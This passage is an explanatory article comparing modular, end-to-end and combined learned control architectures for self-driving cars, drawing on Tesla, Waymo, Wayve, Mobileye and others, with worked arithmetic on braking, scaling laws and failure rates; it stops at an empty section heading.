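# Modular and end-to-end AI control in safety-critical systems

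## What modular, end-to-end and combined control systems are

Modular control and end-to-end control are two ways of building software that turns sensor readings into a machine's actions, such as braking a car or opening a valve in a chemical plant. A modular system splits the job into parts with defined tasks, and each part passes the next a result that an engineer can inspect. End-to-end control, loosely speaking, uses one large learned model that takes in sensor data and outputs actions. Many systems now combine the two, often by adding a separate part that tests the learned model's proposed actions and can reject them. The choice among these designs matters most where a wrong action can kill someone. Engineers have debated it most openly for self-driving cars, and most of the evidence comes from them too.

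### One pedestrian, two designs

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) when a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van 14 metres ahead. If the car brakes hard on dry tarmac, slowing at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 11.2 metres to stop. It covers the remaining 2.8 metres in about two tenths of a second, which is all the time the software and the brakes have to react.

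A classical system has five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply the raw data. Perception software turns the data into a list of nearby objects, such as a pedestrian 14 metres ahead and one metre left of the car's path, walking right at 1.5 metres per second. Prediction software estimates where the pedestrian will go and puts them in front of the car in under a second. Planning software compares several trajectories (paths and speeds for the next few seconds) and picks one that brakes hard. Control software converts the trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle.

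The list of objects is an intermediate representation, meaning data that one part of the system passes to the next. It makes the system easier to debug, because after a near miss an engineer can search the log for the stage that failed. But the planner gets only what is on the list. Kapse notes that a typical detector outputs a box and a class label and drops the rest of the scene, which might include the phone in the pedestrian's hand. Errors also pass from one stage to the next. If perception merges the half-hidden figure with the van, the prediction stage has no separate path to forecast and the car keeps its speed. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) add that engineers tune the detector for average precision and the planner for safety and comfort, so a better detector score need not produce better driving.

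Tesla replaced such a pipeline with a single network. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, describes a model that takes in video and other sensor data and produces the next action, with no explicit step for detecting vehicles or road edges. Sina's *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (2026), a Chinese account of a later talk by Elluswamy, gives the size of the input. Seven 5-megapixel cameras running at 36 frames per second produce about 1.5 billion patches of five by five pixels over 30 seconds of history. Elluswamy rounds this up to 2 billion tokens, the units a network processes. The model outputs two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration.

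Nothing inside that network has to correspond to the word "pedestrian". When the first pixels of a shoulder appear past the edge of the van, the network's internal numbers change, and so do its steering and braking outputs. Elluswamy showed a similar case in the 2025 talk. An older network had driven a little too close to a pedestrian, and Tesla's engineers reran the scene with a newer network inside a learned simulator. The newer network began to move the car over as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a parked car. The clip, which Tesla chose, is decent evidence that a network can react to such an event without an explicit detection step, but it doesn't show how often the network fails to react.

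Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a design somewhere between modular and end-to-end. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gives the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car to explain why the company keeps a fast component that locates each object with the help of lidar. A slower vision-language model interprets the scene as a whole, and a third component turns the output of both into a trajectory.

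### Three questions inside one word

Dragomir Anguelov, who heads Waymo's work on AI foundations, has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained and does not specify its structure. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," he said, as quoted by Understanding AI.

A little notation shows why he is right. Let a perception part with adjustable weights θ turn sensor data x into an intermediate representation z, and let a planning part with weights φ turn z into an action a. Engineers who train the parts separately use two error measures, one that compares z with objects that people have labelled by hand and another that compares a with good driving. Engineers who train end-to-end use one error L, measured on the final action, and work backwards through both parts:

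∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂z · ∂z/∂θ

If the car brakes too late in training, developers can use this product to adjust the perception weights as well as the planning weights. The method needs every step in between to be differentiable, so that a small change in input gives a small, computable change in output. A hand-written rule such as "if the gap is under ten metres, brake" does not meet this requirement. The equation holds whether z is an opaque string of numbers or a list of pedestrians with positions and speeds. Chen and colleagues' definition of end-to-end driving also allows either form, since it requires only a fully differentiable program from raw sensor data to a plan or control action. They note that several of the best systems had modules whose weights the developers optimised together.

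The term "end-to-end" conflates three questions: whether engineers trained the parts together, whether the system produces intermediate representations that a person can read, and whether a separate part can overrule the learned model. Knowing that the parts were trained together does not answer the other two questions.

Readable outputs don't always show what determines a car's behavior. Tesla's network can also output a three-dimensional map of occupied space, traffic lights, road edges and a plain-language explanation, but Elluswamy calls all of these auxiliary because the car acts only on the control output. A side output could therefore list a pedestrian correctly while the steering output ignored the pedestrian, and an engineer reading the log would be wrongly reassured. Waymo's readable outputs are more closely tied to the car's actions. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*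 (2025) describes a Waymo model whose components exchange both learned numerical codes and compact descriptions of objects and roads. Waymo's onboard safety validation uses these descriptions, but the learned codes still carry information that nobody can read directly.

A monolithic system, strictly speaking, is one learned model from sensors to actions, with no separate part that can overrule it. Duplicate hardware does not make such a system less monolithic. According to Sina, Tesla's cars carry two computers that run in parallel and check each other, and one takes over if the other fails. This guards against a broken chip, but if both computers run the same network, both will make the same mistake about a pedestrian.

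### Rules, checkers and fallbacks

A rule-based component is a part whose behaviour a person has written down as code, formulas or logic. For example, developers of traffic simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets each car's acceleration from its own speed, the speed of the car in front and a desired safety distance. A knowledge base is a store of explicit statements that a system can look up and apply, such as "give way to a pedestrian on a marked crossing". High-definition maps store some of this knowledge for a single town. *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, by the developers of the open-source driving software Autoware, describes maps that encode lane layouts, traffic light positions and rights of way.

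A checker tests each proposed action against limits and can reject it. Autoware has one that rejects trajectories that exceed the vehicle's limits, cross prohibited map boundaries, or break traffic-light and crosswalk rules, although the current release does not enable it. A checker can include more than rules. Waymo describes its validation layer as "AI-based" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) and says it tests every trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws.

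When a checker rejects a trajectory, a simpler behaviour called the fallback takes over. In the street with the van, the learned model might output a trajectory that holds 30 miles per hour. The checker calculates that this trajectory meets the pedestrian's predicted position and rejects it, and the fallback brakes to a stop. This works only if the checker has its own usable information about the pedestrian. A fallback can also be dangerous in the wrong setting, such as a full stop in the fast lane of a motorway.

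### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a system's output with a recording, which the output cannot change. If a human driver braked for the pedestrian, the test measures how far the system's planned trajectory departs from the human's. A plan that brakes a fifth of a second late stops less than three metres from where the human did. That is a small measured error, but it uses up nearly the whole margin in the example above. The test can also give good driving a low score. Chen and colleagues give the example of merging into a turning lane, where merging now and merging later may both be fine but only the choice in the recording scores well.

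In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the system's actions change what happens next. If it brakes late, the car gets closer to a pedestrian, who may jump back, and the system must respond to the new situation. Firms that disagree on most other questions agree that open-loop tests have limits. Elluswamy warns that excellent open-loop results may not translate into good driving, and Waymo likens open-loop replay to stepping into a video in which the traffic ignores the car. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that closed-loop results from a simulator do not necessarily carry over to real streets.

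### Supervised and driverless operation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road and intervenes when needed. At Level 4, the system drives within set conditions and no human has to take over. In *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval, Tesla places its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) product at Level 2 and stresses that the level describes who is responsible, not how capable the software is. If the driver stops paying attention and ignores the warnings, the car slows to a stop.

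The difference changes what engineers must show about the software. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, and an attentive driver catches 99 of every 100. Together they crash once every million miles. Without the driver, the same model crashes a hundred times as often, unless engineers make it a hundred times better or add a checker that catches as many mistakes as the driver did. In its dossier, Tesla likewise attributes its low collision rates to a whole system that includes driver monitoring and driver education, and argues that safety does not depend on the software performing flawlessly.

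This is why mileage totals from the two kinds of operation cannot be compared directly. According to Sina, Tesla's customers had driven about 10.8 billion miles with the supervised system by June 2026, while Waymo reports more than 200 million miles with no one at the wheel. The smaller figure is better evidence of whether software can drive alone. One firm can also operate in both ways at once. Electrek reports that Tesla told California regulators in February 2026 that its ride service there used the Level 2 system with a licensed driver in the car. TMTPost's *让人类交出方向盘* (2026) reports that Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without steering wheel or pedals, went into service in Austin in September 2026.

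### From ALVINN to large driving models

Learned driving goes back more than three decades. ALVINN, a three-layer neural network from 1989, followed real roads. According to Kapse, it had 1,217 inputs (a camera image of 30 by 32 units, a laser range image of 8 by 32 and one feedback unit), 29 hidden units and 46 outputs that coded how sharply to turn. Its abilities beyond road following depended on how varied its training examples were, and later learned systems have the same limit.

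For the next quarter of a century, most work went into modular systems instead. In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could cross 240 kilometres of the Mojave Desert unaided, and nobody finished. Its 2007 Urban Challenge set a 96-kilometre course through a mock town, where vehicles had to obey traffic law. The leading teams, and the companies that hired from them, built their systems from separate modules and a lot of hand-written logic. Waymo recalls using separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and detect when a light had turned green, and now calls the result "modular spaghetti".

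The chip maker NVIDIA revived the single-network approach in 2016 with a prototype that steered from camera images. Wayve, a British start-up, was founded on the same approach a year later. The larger shift began in about 2023, when Tesla discarded most of its explicit code. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces the change through versions 12 to 14 of Tesla's software and calls the systems that replaced the old pipelines "large driving models". In 2024 Waymo published EMMA, a research model that went straight from camera data to trajectories, but found that it was weak at spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computation. By late 2025 Waymo described its commercial fleet as using several components that its engineers train together.

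Autoware's default stack is still rule-based. Its developers plan to switch to a learned planner, then to learned perception as well, and then to a single network. Finally, they plan to add a "safety guardian" that compares the network's plan with the output of separate perception modules.

### Six systems compared

Labels are a poor guide to what firms have built. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, and General Motors both use the term "compound AI system" for several learned and hand-written parts joined by ordinary code, which Mobileye's *Autonomous decisions* calls "glue code". But the two firms differ on whether to train the parts together. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes layers that its engineers develop and refine independently, while Agarwal's *Compound AI* (2026), written for General Motors, describes training in which errors in the final trajectory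 flow back into a network that all the parts share.

NVIDIA pairs two complete stacks, one end-to-end and one classical. Wayve is the hardest to classify because its diagram of a single model contains a "safety expert sub-system", and Understanding AI could find no details of what that sub-system does. Nearly everything in the table comes from the firms' own descriptions, which may not match the software in customers' cars.

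| Firm | Parts trained together? | Readable intermediate representations? | Separate part that can overrule the model? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Yes, one network | Side outputs only; the controls do not have to pass through them | Not disclosed. The cars have automatic emergency braking, but its independence from the driving network is undisclosed. At Level 2 the human driver can overrule | *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*; Tesla |
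| Wayve | Yes, one model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; role of the "safety expert sub-system" unexplained | Understanding AI |
| Waymo | Yes, across several components | Yes: objects, their attributes and a road graph, alongside learned codes | Yes: an onboard layer that checks every trajectory | Waymo; Waymo |
| Mobileye | Partly; extent not disclosed | Yes, between sensing, planning and acting | Yes: formal safety layers govern safety-critical control | Mobileye; Mobileye |
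| General Motors | Yes, with some parts pre-trained separately | Yes: object tracks and maps | Yes: guardrails for physics, drivable space and safety margins; their independence is not disclosed | Agarwal |
| NVIDIA | Yes within the end-to-end stack; the classical stack is separate | Not disclosed for the end-to-end stack | Yes: the classical stack adds guardrails; how the two settle a conflict is not disclosed | NVIDIA; NVIDIA |

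## The case for one learned model

Of the six firms in the table, Tesla and Wayve come closest to a monolithic system, and executives of both have explained why they chose it. Tesla abandoned a modular system. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Ashok Elluswamy admits that the old approach was much easier to debug, but says his engineers could not put human preferences into code. Wayve began with a single network. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, chief executive Alex Kendall says the idea remained contrarian for many years after he first pitched it to investors.

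### Judgements that are hard to write down

Elluswamy's favourite example is a puddle. A car on a two-way road can drive through it or swing briefly into the oncoming lane.

A conventional planner adds up penalties for each candidate trajectory and picks the one with the lowest total. If engineers set a penalty of 5 for driving through a puddle and 50 for entering the oncoming lane, the car drives through every puddle, even on a straight, empty road. If they cut the second penalty to 3, the car enters the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle whenever its sensors detect no oncoming vehicle, even just before the crest of a hill, where they could not detect one. Engineers can add terms for visibility, the depth of the puddle and a cyclist close behind, but they have to weigh each new term against all the others.

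Braking early for an obstacle makes a car slow, but braking late is uncomfortable, and the right moment changes with speed. Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems", according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. The name comes from the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit, though most of these choices are far more mundane. Tesla trains its model on recordings of human drivers, whose choices already contain the trade-offs.

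This is a good argument against fixed penalties but a weaker one against modules, because engineers can train a learned planner on the same recordings and use it in a modular system. That planner could learn when to go round a puddle if the perception software passed on information about the puddle and the sight lines. So the case for removing the interface between perception and planning depends on what information it loses.

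### What an object list leaves out

Two people may be standing still at the kerb, each a metre from the road. One has turned away to talk to a friend. The other faces the road, looking at a phone, with their weight on the front foot. A typical detector records each of them as a stationary pedestrian one metre from the road.

In the notation used earlier, perception turns sensor data x into a list z = f(x), and the planner computes an action a = π(z). The two scenes give different sensor data, x₁ and x₂, but f(x₁) = f(x₂). The planner therefore outputs the same action in both scenes, and no improvement to the planner can change that.

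As an invented example, suppose that 10 of every 100 people who stand at this kerb step out. Nine of those 10 lean forward first, but so do 9 of the 90 who stay put. A planner that gets only positions and speeds faces the same 10% risk with each person, so it can either slow for all 100 or slow for nobody and be unprepared for the 10 who step out. A planner that also gets posture can slow for only the 18 who lean forward and be unprepared for one.

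The list can also hide uncertainty. If the detector puts the chance that a half-hidden shape is a person at 45%, and engineers have set the cut-off at 50%, the planner receives a list without that person. Engineers could pass on the 45%, but then the later stages must handle every combination of uncertain objects. Ten such objects, each either present or absent, make 1,024 possible scenes. Elluswamy says that carrying uncertainty through a whole modular system is really hard.

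Even with a posture field added, the engineer who designs the list still has to guess in advance what else will matter. Elluswamy (2026) makes this general point in *Ashok Elluswamy*, a talk at the Scaled ML conference. In one clip, a Tesla waits for a line of chickens, including a straggler, to cross the road. In another, the car backs up and goes around some geese that are standing still. The cue is in how the birds' legs move, and he asks whether Tesla was supposed to build a chicken-leg detector.

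Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov agrees with this part of the argument. "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer," he told Understanding AI. The publication suspects that Waymo's learned codes represent each object as a vector whose format emerges in training. A pedestrian's vector might hold the positions of the head, arms and legs. The information-loss argument therefore succeeds against the hand-specified list, but does not show that one component is better than Waymo's three.

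The argument is also limited because it applies to ideal planners, which can ignore surplus information. For them, the best possible plan from raw sensor data is at least as good as the best possible plan from a list. A network that learns from finite data can do worse with more inputs, because some of them will happen to correlate with the right action without being the reason for it. Elluswamy lists these "spurious correlations" among Tesla's main difficulties, and the amount of data needed to eliminate them is one of the main arguments for modules.

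### Errors in series

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a study led by NVIDIA, name compounding errors alongside information loss as a drawback of modular designs. The usual sum takes the five classical stages and supposes that each is right 99% of the time:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.951

Five good stages make a system that is wrong about one time in twenty.

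This calculation assumes that the stages fail independently and that any single failure ruins the result. Neither assumption holds well in a car. If the detector places a pedestrian ten centimetres too far left, a planner that keeps a metre clear will still pass safely. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame, tracking software can carry the last known position forward until the next frame arrives a tenth of a second later. If later stages compensate for nine in ten of the errors made by each of the first four stages, but nothing compensates for errors in the fifth, the success rate becomes 0.999⁴ × 0.99 ≈ 0.986, and the failure rate drops from 4.9% to 1.4%.

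Other errors pass through uncorrected. If perception keeps merging the half-hidden figure with the van, no later stage can recover the figure. The 99% matters less than how often a stage makes a lasting mistake that later stages cannot detect.

A single network is also a chain of many layers, and the same arithmetic would apply to it if anyone could define what makes one layer's output correct. Its advantage comes from training all the layers together. "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs," Elluswamy wrote in the post that Teslarati quotes. Engineers who develop a planner separately may train it on clean, human-labelled objects, so it isn't exposed to the detector's mistakes until the two run together. In joint training, the planning layers are exposed to those mistakes from the start and can adapt to them. The same error signal also improves perception where it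 affects the driving, so detecting a pedestrian stepping off the kerb counts for more than detecting a parked car eighty metres behind.

This is a real gain, but Waymo gets it too, by training its separate components together.

Elluswamy also argues that branching code takes longer in some scenes than in others, while a network can perform the same computation at every step, so engineers know how long each decision will take. This matters when a car has only two tenths of a second to spare before a pedestrian. Networks that output controls directly have this advantage, but models that write out their reasoning token by token can be slow and unpredictable, which is one reason Waymo keeps a separate fast component. Elluswamy says Tesla's model can produce reasoning too, but not all of it in the time the car has to act.

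### What more data buys

Elluswamy says Tesla is "on the right side of the bitter lesson", a phrase AI researchers use for the tendency of general methods with more data and computing power to overtake hand-engineered ones. If this pattern holds for driving, a simple network that is slightly worse today may be the better long-term choice.

Naumann and colleagues tested how much an end-to-end driving model improves with more data alone. They built a simple network that took camera images, the car's current motion and a navigation instruction, and output one trajectory for the next three seconds. They trained it to copy human drivers on sets of recordings that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 hours, drawn from more than 10 countries, and tested it in places that did not appear in the training data. Their main measure was the distance between the car's predicted position after three seconds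 and the human driver's actual position.

The error fell steadily along a curve of the form

y = ε + βxᶜ

where x is hours of data, c was about −0.4, and ε is a floor that no amount of data gets below. By the end the gains were small. Going from 4,096 hours to 8,192 cut the error from 93.6 centimetres to 91.2. The researchers estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000, which is 33 times everything they had. The floor in their fitted curve implies that even unlimited data would take only about 7% off the remaining error. And the forecasts leaned optimistic: an earlier fit had predicted that the network would reach its final accuracy with 4,793 hours, and it needed 8,192.

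A bigger network helped far more. Increasing the parameter count from 18.4 million to 31.5 million let the network match the smaller one's best error with about 3,000 hours of data. This fits the bitter lesson, which is a claim about data and model size growing together. Both networks are tiny by current standards.

The closed-loop results fit the argument less well. The researchers tested their networks in a photorealistic simulator, on two motorway scenarios with very little traffic, and measured how far the car drove before it left the drivable area. The distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre, while the open-loop scores kept improving. Neither a larger planning component nor training on altered images, which was meant to narrow the gap between real and simulated video, helped.

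The researchers blame part of this on covariate shift. A network that copies human drivers learns mostly from views from the middle of the lane. Once it drifts half a metre, its cameras produce views that are rare in the recordings, so its next output is a little worse and the drift grows. More hours of good driving add few examples of how to recover. The usual remedies are to add recordings of recoveries or to train in closed loop, and both Tesla and Wayve have built learned simulators that could supply such experience. The plateau is therefore evidence against pure imitation more than against using a single network.

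Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports the more encouraging result. It covers a family of transformer models trained on about 500,000 hours of driving, some sixty times NVIDIA's largest set. Performance improved as a power law of the computation used in training, and closed-loop scores also improved. The models forecast what other road users will do and plan the car's response, two stages in the middle of the classical pipeline. The study is good evidence that learned planners keep improving with scale, but it doesn't show that perception has to be in the same network.

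Which data a firm collects matters as well as how much. In the NVIDIA recordings, 92% of the driving was plain lane keeping. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios worked better than adding randomly chosen ones. Tesla's advantage, if the company's figures are right, is that it can be very selective. Elluswamy says the fleet can produce 500 years of driving a day, so it could record the 273,000 hours in the NVIDIA estimate in an hour and a half. Tesla discards nearly all of the fleet's data and keeps what its triggers pick out, such as a school bus, a fire engine crossing, or a driver doing something the model had not predicted.

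Kendall told Sequoia Capital that when Wayve expanded from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of local data to get within 10% of its best performance, and less data in each later market. Its measures of safety and comfort barely changed from country to country, but navigation and road signs were harder. These are Wayve's own measures, from cars under test, so they are better evidence that a learned driver can adapt to new countries than that it is safe in any one of them.

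### Opacity and bad habits

Kendall says people in the industry told him for years that an end-to-end network would never work because nobody could see what it was doing. He now replies that tools for inspecting networks have become much better, and that it is naive to expect to trace an intelligent machine's behaviour to a single line of code.

Tesla and Wayve have both built such tools. During training, Tesla's engineers can attach the side outputs described earlier, such as the three-dimensional map and the explanation in words, but leave them off in the car to save time. Wayve built LINGO, a model that drives and answers questions about the risks it identifies.

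These outputs help engineers find faults, such as a pedestrian missing from the map. They are less useful as reassurance, because Tesla's car does not act on them. At least one customer remains uneasy about Wayve's system. Nissan plans to sell a van with the system in Japan by March 2028. Norihiko Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called it the "most advanced" but found it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

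The second objection is that a network trained on human drivers will copy their faults, such as rolling through stop signs. Tesla and Wayve reply that they choose what the network copies. Kendall says Wayve can clearly separate assertive from aggressive driving in its data. This works for faults that somebody has thought to look for. A habit that nearly all drivers share is harder to filter out, because removing every clip that shows it would leave little data.

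Firms therefore add a second stage of training. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common method in which developers first train a model to imitate competent drivers, then use reinforcement learning to adjust it according to a reward. The reward can favour wider safety margins, legal driving and fewer human interventions, so the model is no longer limited to imitating people.

But Tesla's engineers still have to codify some values when they write the reward, such as how many seconds of delay to accept for a slightly wider gap to a cyclist. This is the same kind of trade-off as the puddle problem, which Elluswamy complained that engineers could not solve in code. Writing a reward is easier than writing a full planner, because a reward can score outcomes, such as a collision or a passenger thrown forward, and leave the network to work out what to do about each puddle. Training with the reward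 also starts from a model that already drives like a person.

### Wayve in London

Wayve began carrying Uber passengers in London on 3 September 2026. Wayve (2026) says the cars, electric Ford Mustangs, can take riders anywhere in the city except the airports. The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reports that a licensed driver sits in every car and is legally responsible for it. Transport for London approved up to 15 cars as ordinary private hire vehicles for a one-year trial. Neither company has the separate permit needed to remove the driver.

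The trial will test the model on narrow streets full of cyclists and roadworks, but only under supervision. Elluswamy says Tesla has gone further, carrying passengers in Austin without a safety monitor since January 2026. A later section covers Tesla's road record.

It is unclear how monolithic Wayve's own system is. Kendall scorns firms that want end-to-end AI "with hard constraints". He told Sequoia Capital that mixing a rule-based stack with a learned one often gets "the worst of both worlds". But in the same interview he said Wayve cannot just add data and hope hallucinations go away, and needs an architecture that is safe by design.

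The "safety expert" in Wayve's diagram may be part of that architecture. A 2024 Wayve post described an "Emergency Reflex subsystem", trained with the help of simulation and able to take in extra sensors, which Understanding AI thought sounded a little like Waymo's fast component. Shirouzu reports that Wayve's system now produces a "safety map" of surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths through it. The system is still one network with some internal structure if the map only informs the choice of trajectory, but it has a learned checker if the map can veto one. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice-president of AI, objects to pre-programmed safety logic because it "becomes brittle" in unusual situations, which would not rule out a learned veto.

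Some customers will get a second safety system anyway. Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles* reports that carmakers will be able to install Wayve's model alongside active safety software from the chip maker Qualcomm. Such software typically brakes in an emergency no matter who or what is driving, so a car with both would not be controlled by one model alone, even if Wayve's network were monolithic.

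## The case for separate modules and explicit rules

Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, have argued for a decade that a single network trained on driving recordings will need an impractical amount of data before it can drive safely on its own. Mobileye uses neural networks throughout its systems, and the two want networks embedded in an engineered structure. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) call the end-to-end approach "neither necessary nor sufficient". Mobileye sells systems of the kind they recommend, so their arithmetic deserves checking, though in one case it understates their point.

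### Bias and variance

A learned model can go wrong because its form is too simple to match reality, which statisticians call bias, or because it fits the quirks of its training examples and does badly on new ones, which they call variance.

Suppose an engineer has ten measurements of a car's braking distance at different speeds. A straight line fits them poorly because braking distance grows with the square of speed, and this kind of error is called bias. A curve with ten adjustable numbers passes through every measurement, including the one where the test driver braked late, but it has high variance and swings wildly between the measurements. A formula with speed squared and one adjustable number avoids most of both problems, but choosing it requires knowing the physics beforehand.

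In their 2024 essay for Mobileye, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz apply the trade-off between bias and variance to driving. Their intermediate representation, the "sensing state", lists road users, lanes and obstacles. It adds some bias, because the planner can't respond to anything the list leaves out, such as a pedestrian's posture at the kerb. It also reduces variance, because a planner that gets only a few hundred meaningful numbers can't pick up accidental patterns in shadows or shop fronts. The planner therefore needs fewer examples to learn which inputs matter.

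They concede that a single network also has bias, because it must fit on the car's computer, and that engineers can recover some of the lost information by adding a subsystem that bypasses the list. They also cite a competitor, Waymo, as evidence that the bias of an engineered system can be small enough for safe driving.

### The tractor at the side of the road

The 2024 essay also claims that each subsystem needs exponentially less data than a single network would. The claim goes back to *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016), which starts with testing. If a system fails on a fraction ε of inputs, a tester needs roughly 1/ε examples to see one failure, or about a billion examples for a failure rate of one in a billion.

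Now split the failure into parts. A car hits a vehicle ahead when the vehicle is in a dangerous position (call this event D) and the detector misses it (event M):

P(crash) = P(D) × P(M given D)

The paper assumes that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than one anywhere else, so P(M given D) is no larger than P(M). The paper's reason is that vehicles in dangerous positions are close and therefore easier to detect. Then P(crash) is at most P(D) × P(M). If one image in 1,000 shows a vehicle in a dangerous position and the detector misses one vehicle in 100,000, the bound is one in 100 million. A tester could measure both rates with about a million images.

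The general version covers any failure that requires several events to coincide, such as a camera and a radar both missing the same car. It assumes "approximate independence", meaning that earlier events raise the probability of each later one by at most a factor c. For three events, each with a probability of one in a million, and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of events, which is the basis for the paper's use of the word "exponentially".

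A second result covers the whole system. If all the sub-modules work on at least half of inputs, then

P(system fails) ≤ 2 × (sum of sub-module failure rates) + P(system fails although every sub-module worked)

The argument rests on the assumption that the last term is close to zero. A sudden tyre explosion is the example given, but the term also includes every crash caused by a poor choice of modules. A car could hit a pedestrian because the detector's list leaves out posture, even though the detector and planner both worked correctly. Measuring how often this happens requires testing the whole system, which again takes about 1/ε examples.

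The assumption about dangerous positions can also fail. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is both dangerous and half hidden, so a miss is more likely than usual. Although the paper's title refers to training, its proofs mostly concern how to bound a failure rate. The paper asserts without proof that training a single network would take several orders of magnitude more data than validating it.

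Their argument about training is simpler than the theorem and, I think, easier to accept. A rare type of vehicle appears somewhere in the picture far more often than directly ahead. Suppose a camera records a tractor at the roadside once in 100 hours and one blocking the lane once in 10,000 hours. From the same recordings, a detector that learns from every labelled vehicle gets 100 times as many examples of tractors as a network that learns only from the driver's actions, because drivers rarely react to a tractor at the roadside.

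This is an argument for training on labelled objects, which a firm can do without separate modules. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz say in the 2024 essay that a single network with a side output for the sensing state gets the same benefit. They suspect this is one reason Tesla's network has such an output.

Other theoretical work gives them partial support. *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, a 2017 critique of joint training, argues that engineers divide a problem based on what they know about it, and that joint training ignores this knowledge. Parts with very different jobs can also slow each other's learning, and sometimes make it fail completely. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), which Shalev-Shwartz co-wrote, describes an idealised problem in which the training signal from the final answer shrinks exponentially as the problem grows, until rounding errors can hide it.

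Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, analysed models that produce a chain of steps. If the learner sees every step in training, the number of examples it needs does not depend on the length of the chain. If it sees only the final answer, the number can grow with length at any rate from zero to linear, but not exponentially. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) includes a case where the steps are hard to learn but the final answer takes no examples, because every candidate rule ends in the same answer. A driving equivalent would be teaching a car to tell dog breeds apart when it should brake for all dogs.

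### A thousand rare cases

The 2024 essay also estimates how long it would take to remove rare failures by collecting data. Mobileye's target with carmakers is one critical failure per 10 million hours. The estimate assumes that a system has already reached one per million hours, and that its remaining failures come from 1,000 rare cases, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour. It also assumes that a million cars each drive an hour a day, and that whenever a human has to intervene, the car records the event and engineers fix that case permanently.

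The fleet drives a million hours a day, so it has one failure a day. To reach the target, engineers must fix 900 of the 1,000 cases. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that this would take around three years, roughly the time needed for 900 fixes at one a day.

But failures become rarer as engineers fix them. With 500 cases left, the fleet has one failure every two days, and with 101 left, one every ten days. When n cases remain, the average wait for the next is 1,000/n days, so the total is

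1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 1,000 × ln 10 ≈ 2,300 days

or a little over six years. The first hundred fixes take about 105 days and the last hundred about 690. A larger fleet shortens the wait in proportion. The 500 years of driving a day that Elluswamy claims for Tesla's fleet comes to about 4.4 million hours, which would cut it to a year and a half.

The 1,000 equally likely cases are hypothetical, and according to the paper, nobody knows how the real tail is structured. If some cases were much more common than others, engineers would find those first and the failure rate would drop faster at the start. The example favors the data-driven approach by assuming that one recording is enough for a perfect fix that breaks nothing else. It also puts the approach at a disadvantage by assuming that each fix works for only one case, when training on fallen motorcyclists might also help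 with fallen cyclists. Finally, it relies on a human in every car to notice the failure and intervene.

The calculation also doesn't depend on the system's design, so a modular car with 1,000 undetected weaknesses would take just as long to fix this way. Modules help only if they leave fewer such weaknesses or let engineers find them sooner, as with the tractor on the verge.

The engineers in the example also wait for failures to happen on the road, which Mobileye itself no longer does. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes Meteor, an AI agent that searches for failures. Meteor might find that a detector misses some pedestrians and hypothesize that the detector relies on a head, torso and legs being visible together. It then searches Mobileye's recordings for descriptions such as "torso visible, no legs" and checks whether the error rate on those clips is unusually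 high. If so, the clips become training data. *Diagnosing the long tail* (Mobileye, 2026) describes an additional tool, a simulator called Genario, that generates further variations in rain, snow or darkness.

This could shorten the six years a lot, but ten million hours of recordings would have only a 1% chance of containing a given case that occurs once in a billion hours. Searching recordings works when the rare case belongs to a more common class, such as partly hidden people. For other rare cases, Mobileye depends on how realistic its generated video is.

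### Noise from ordinary driving

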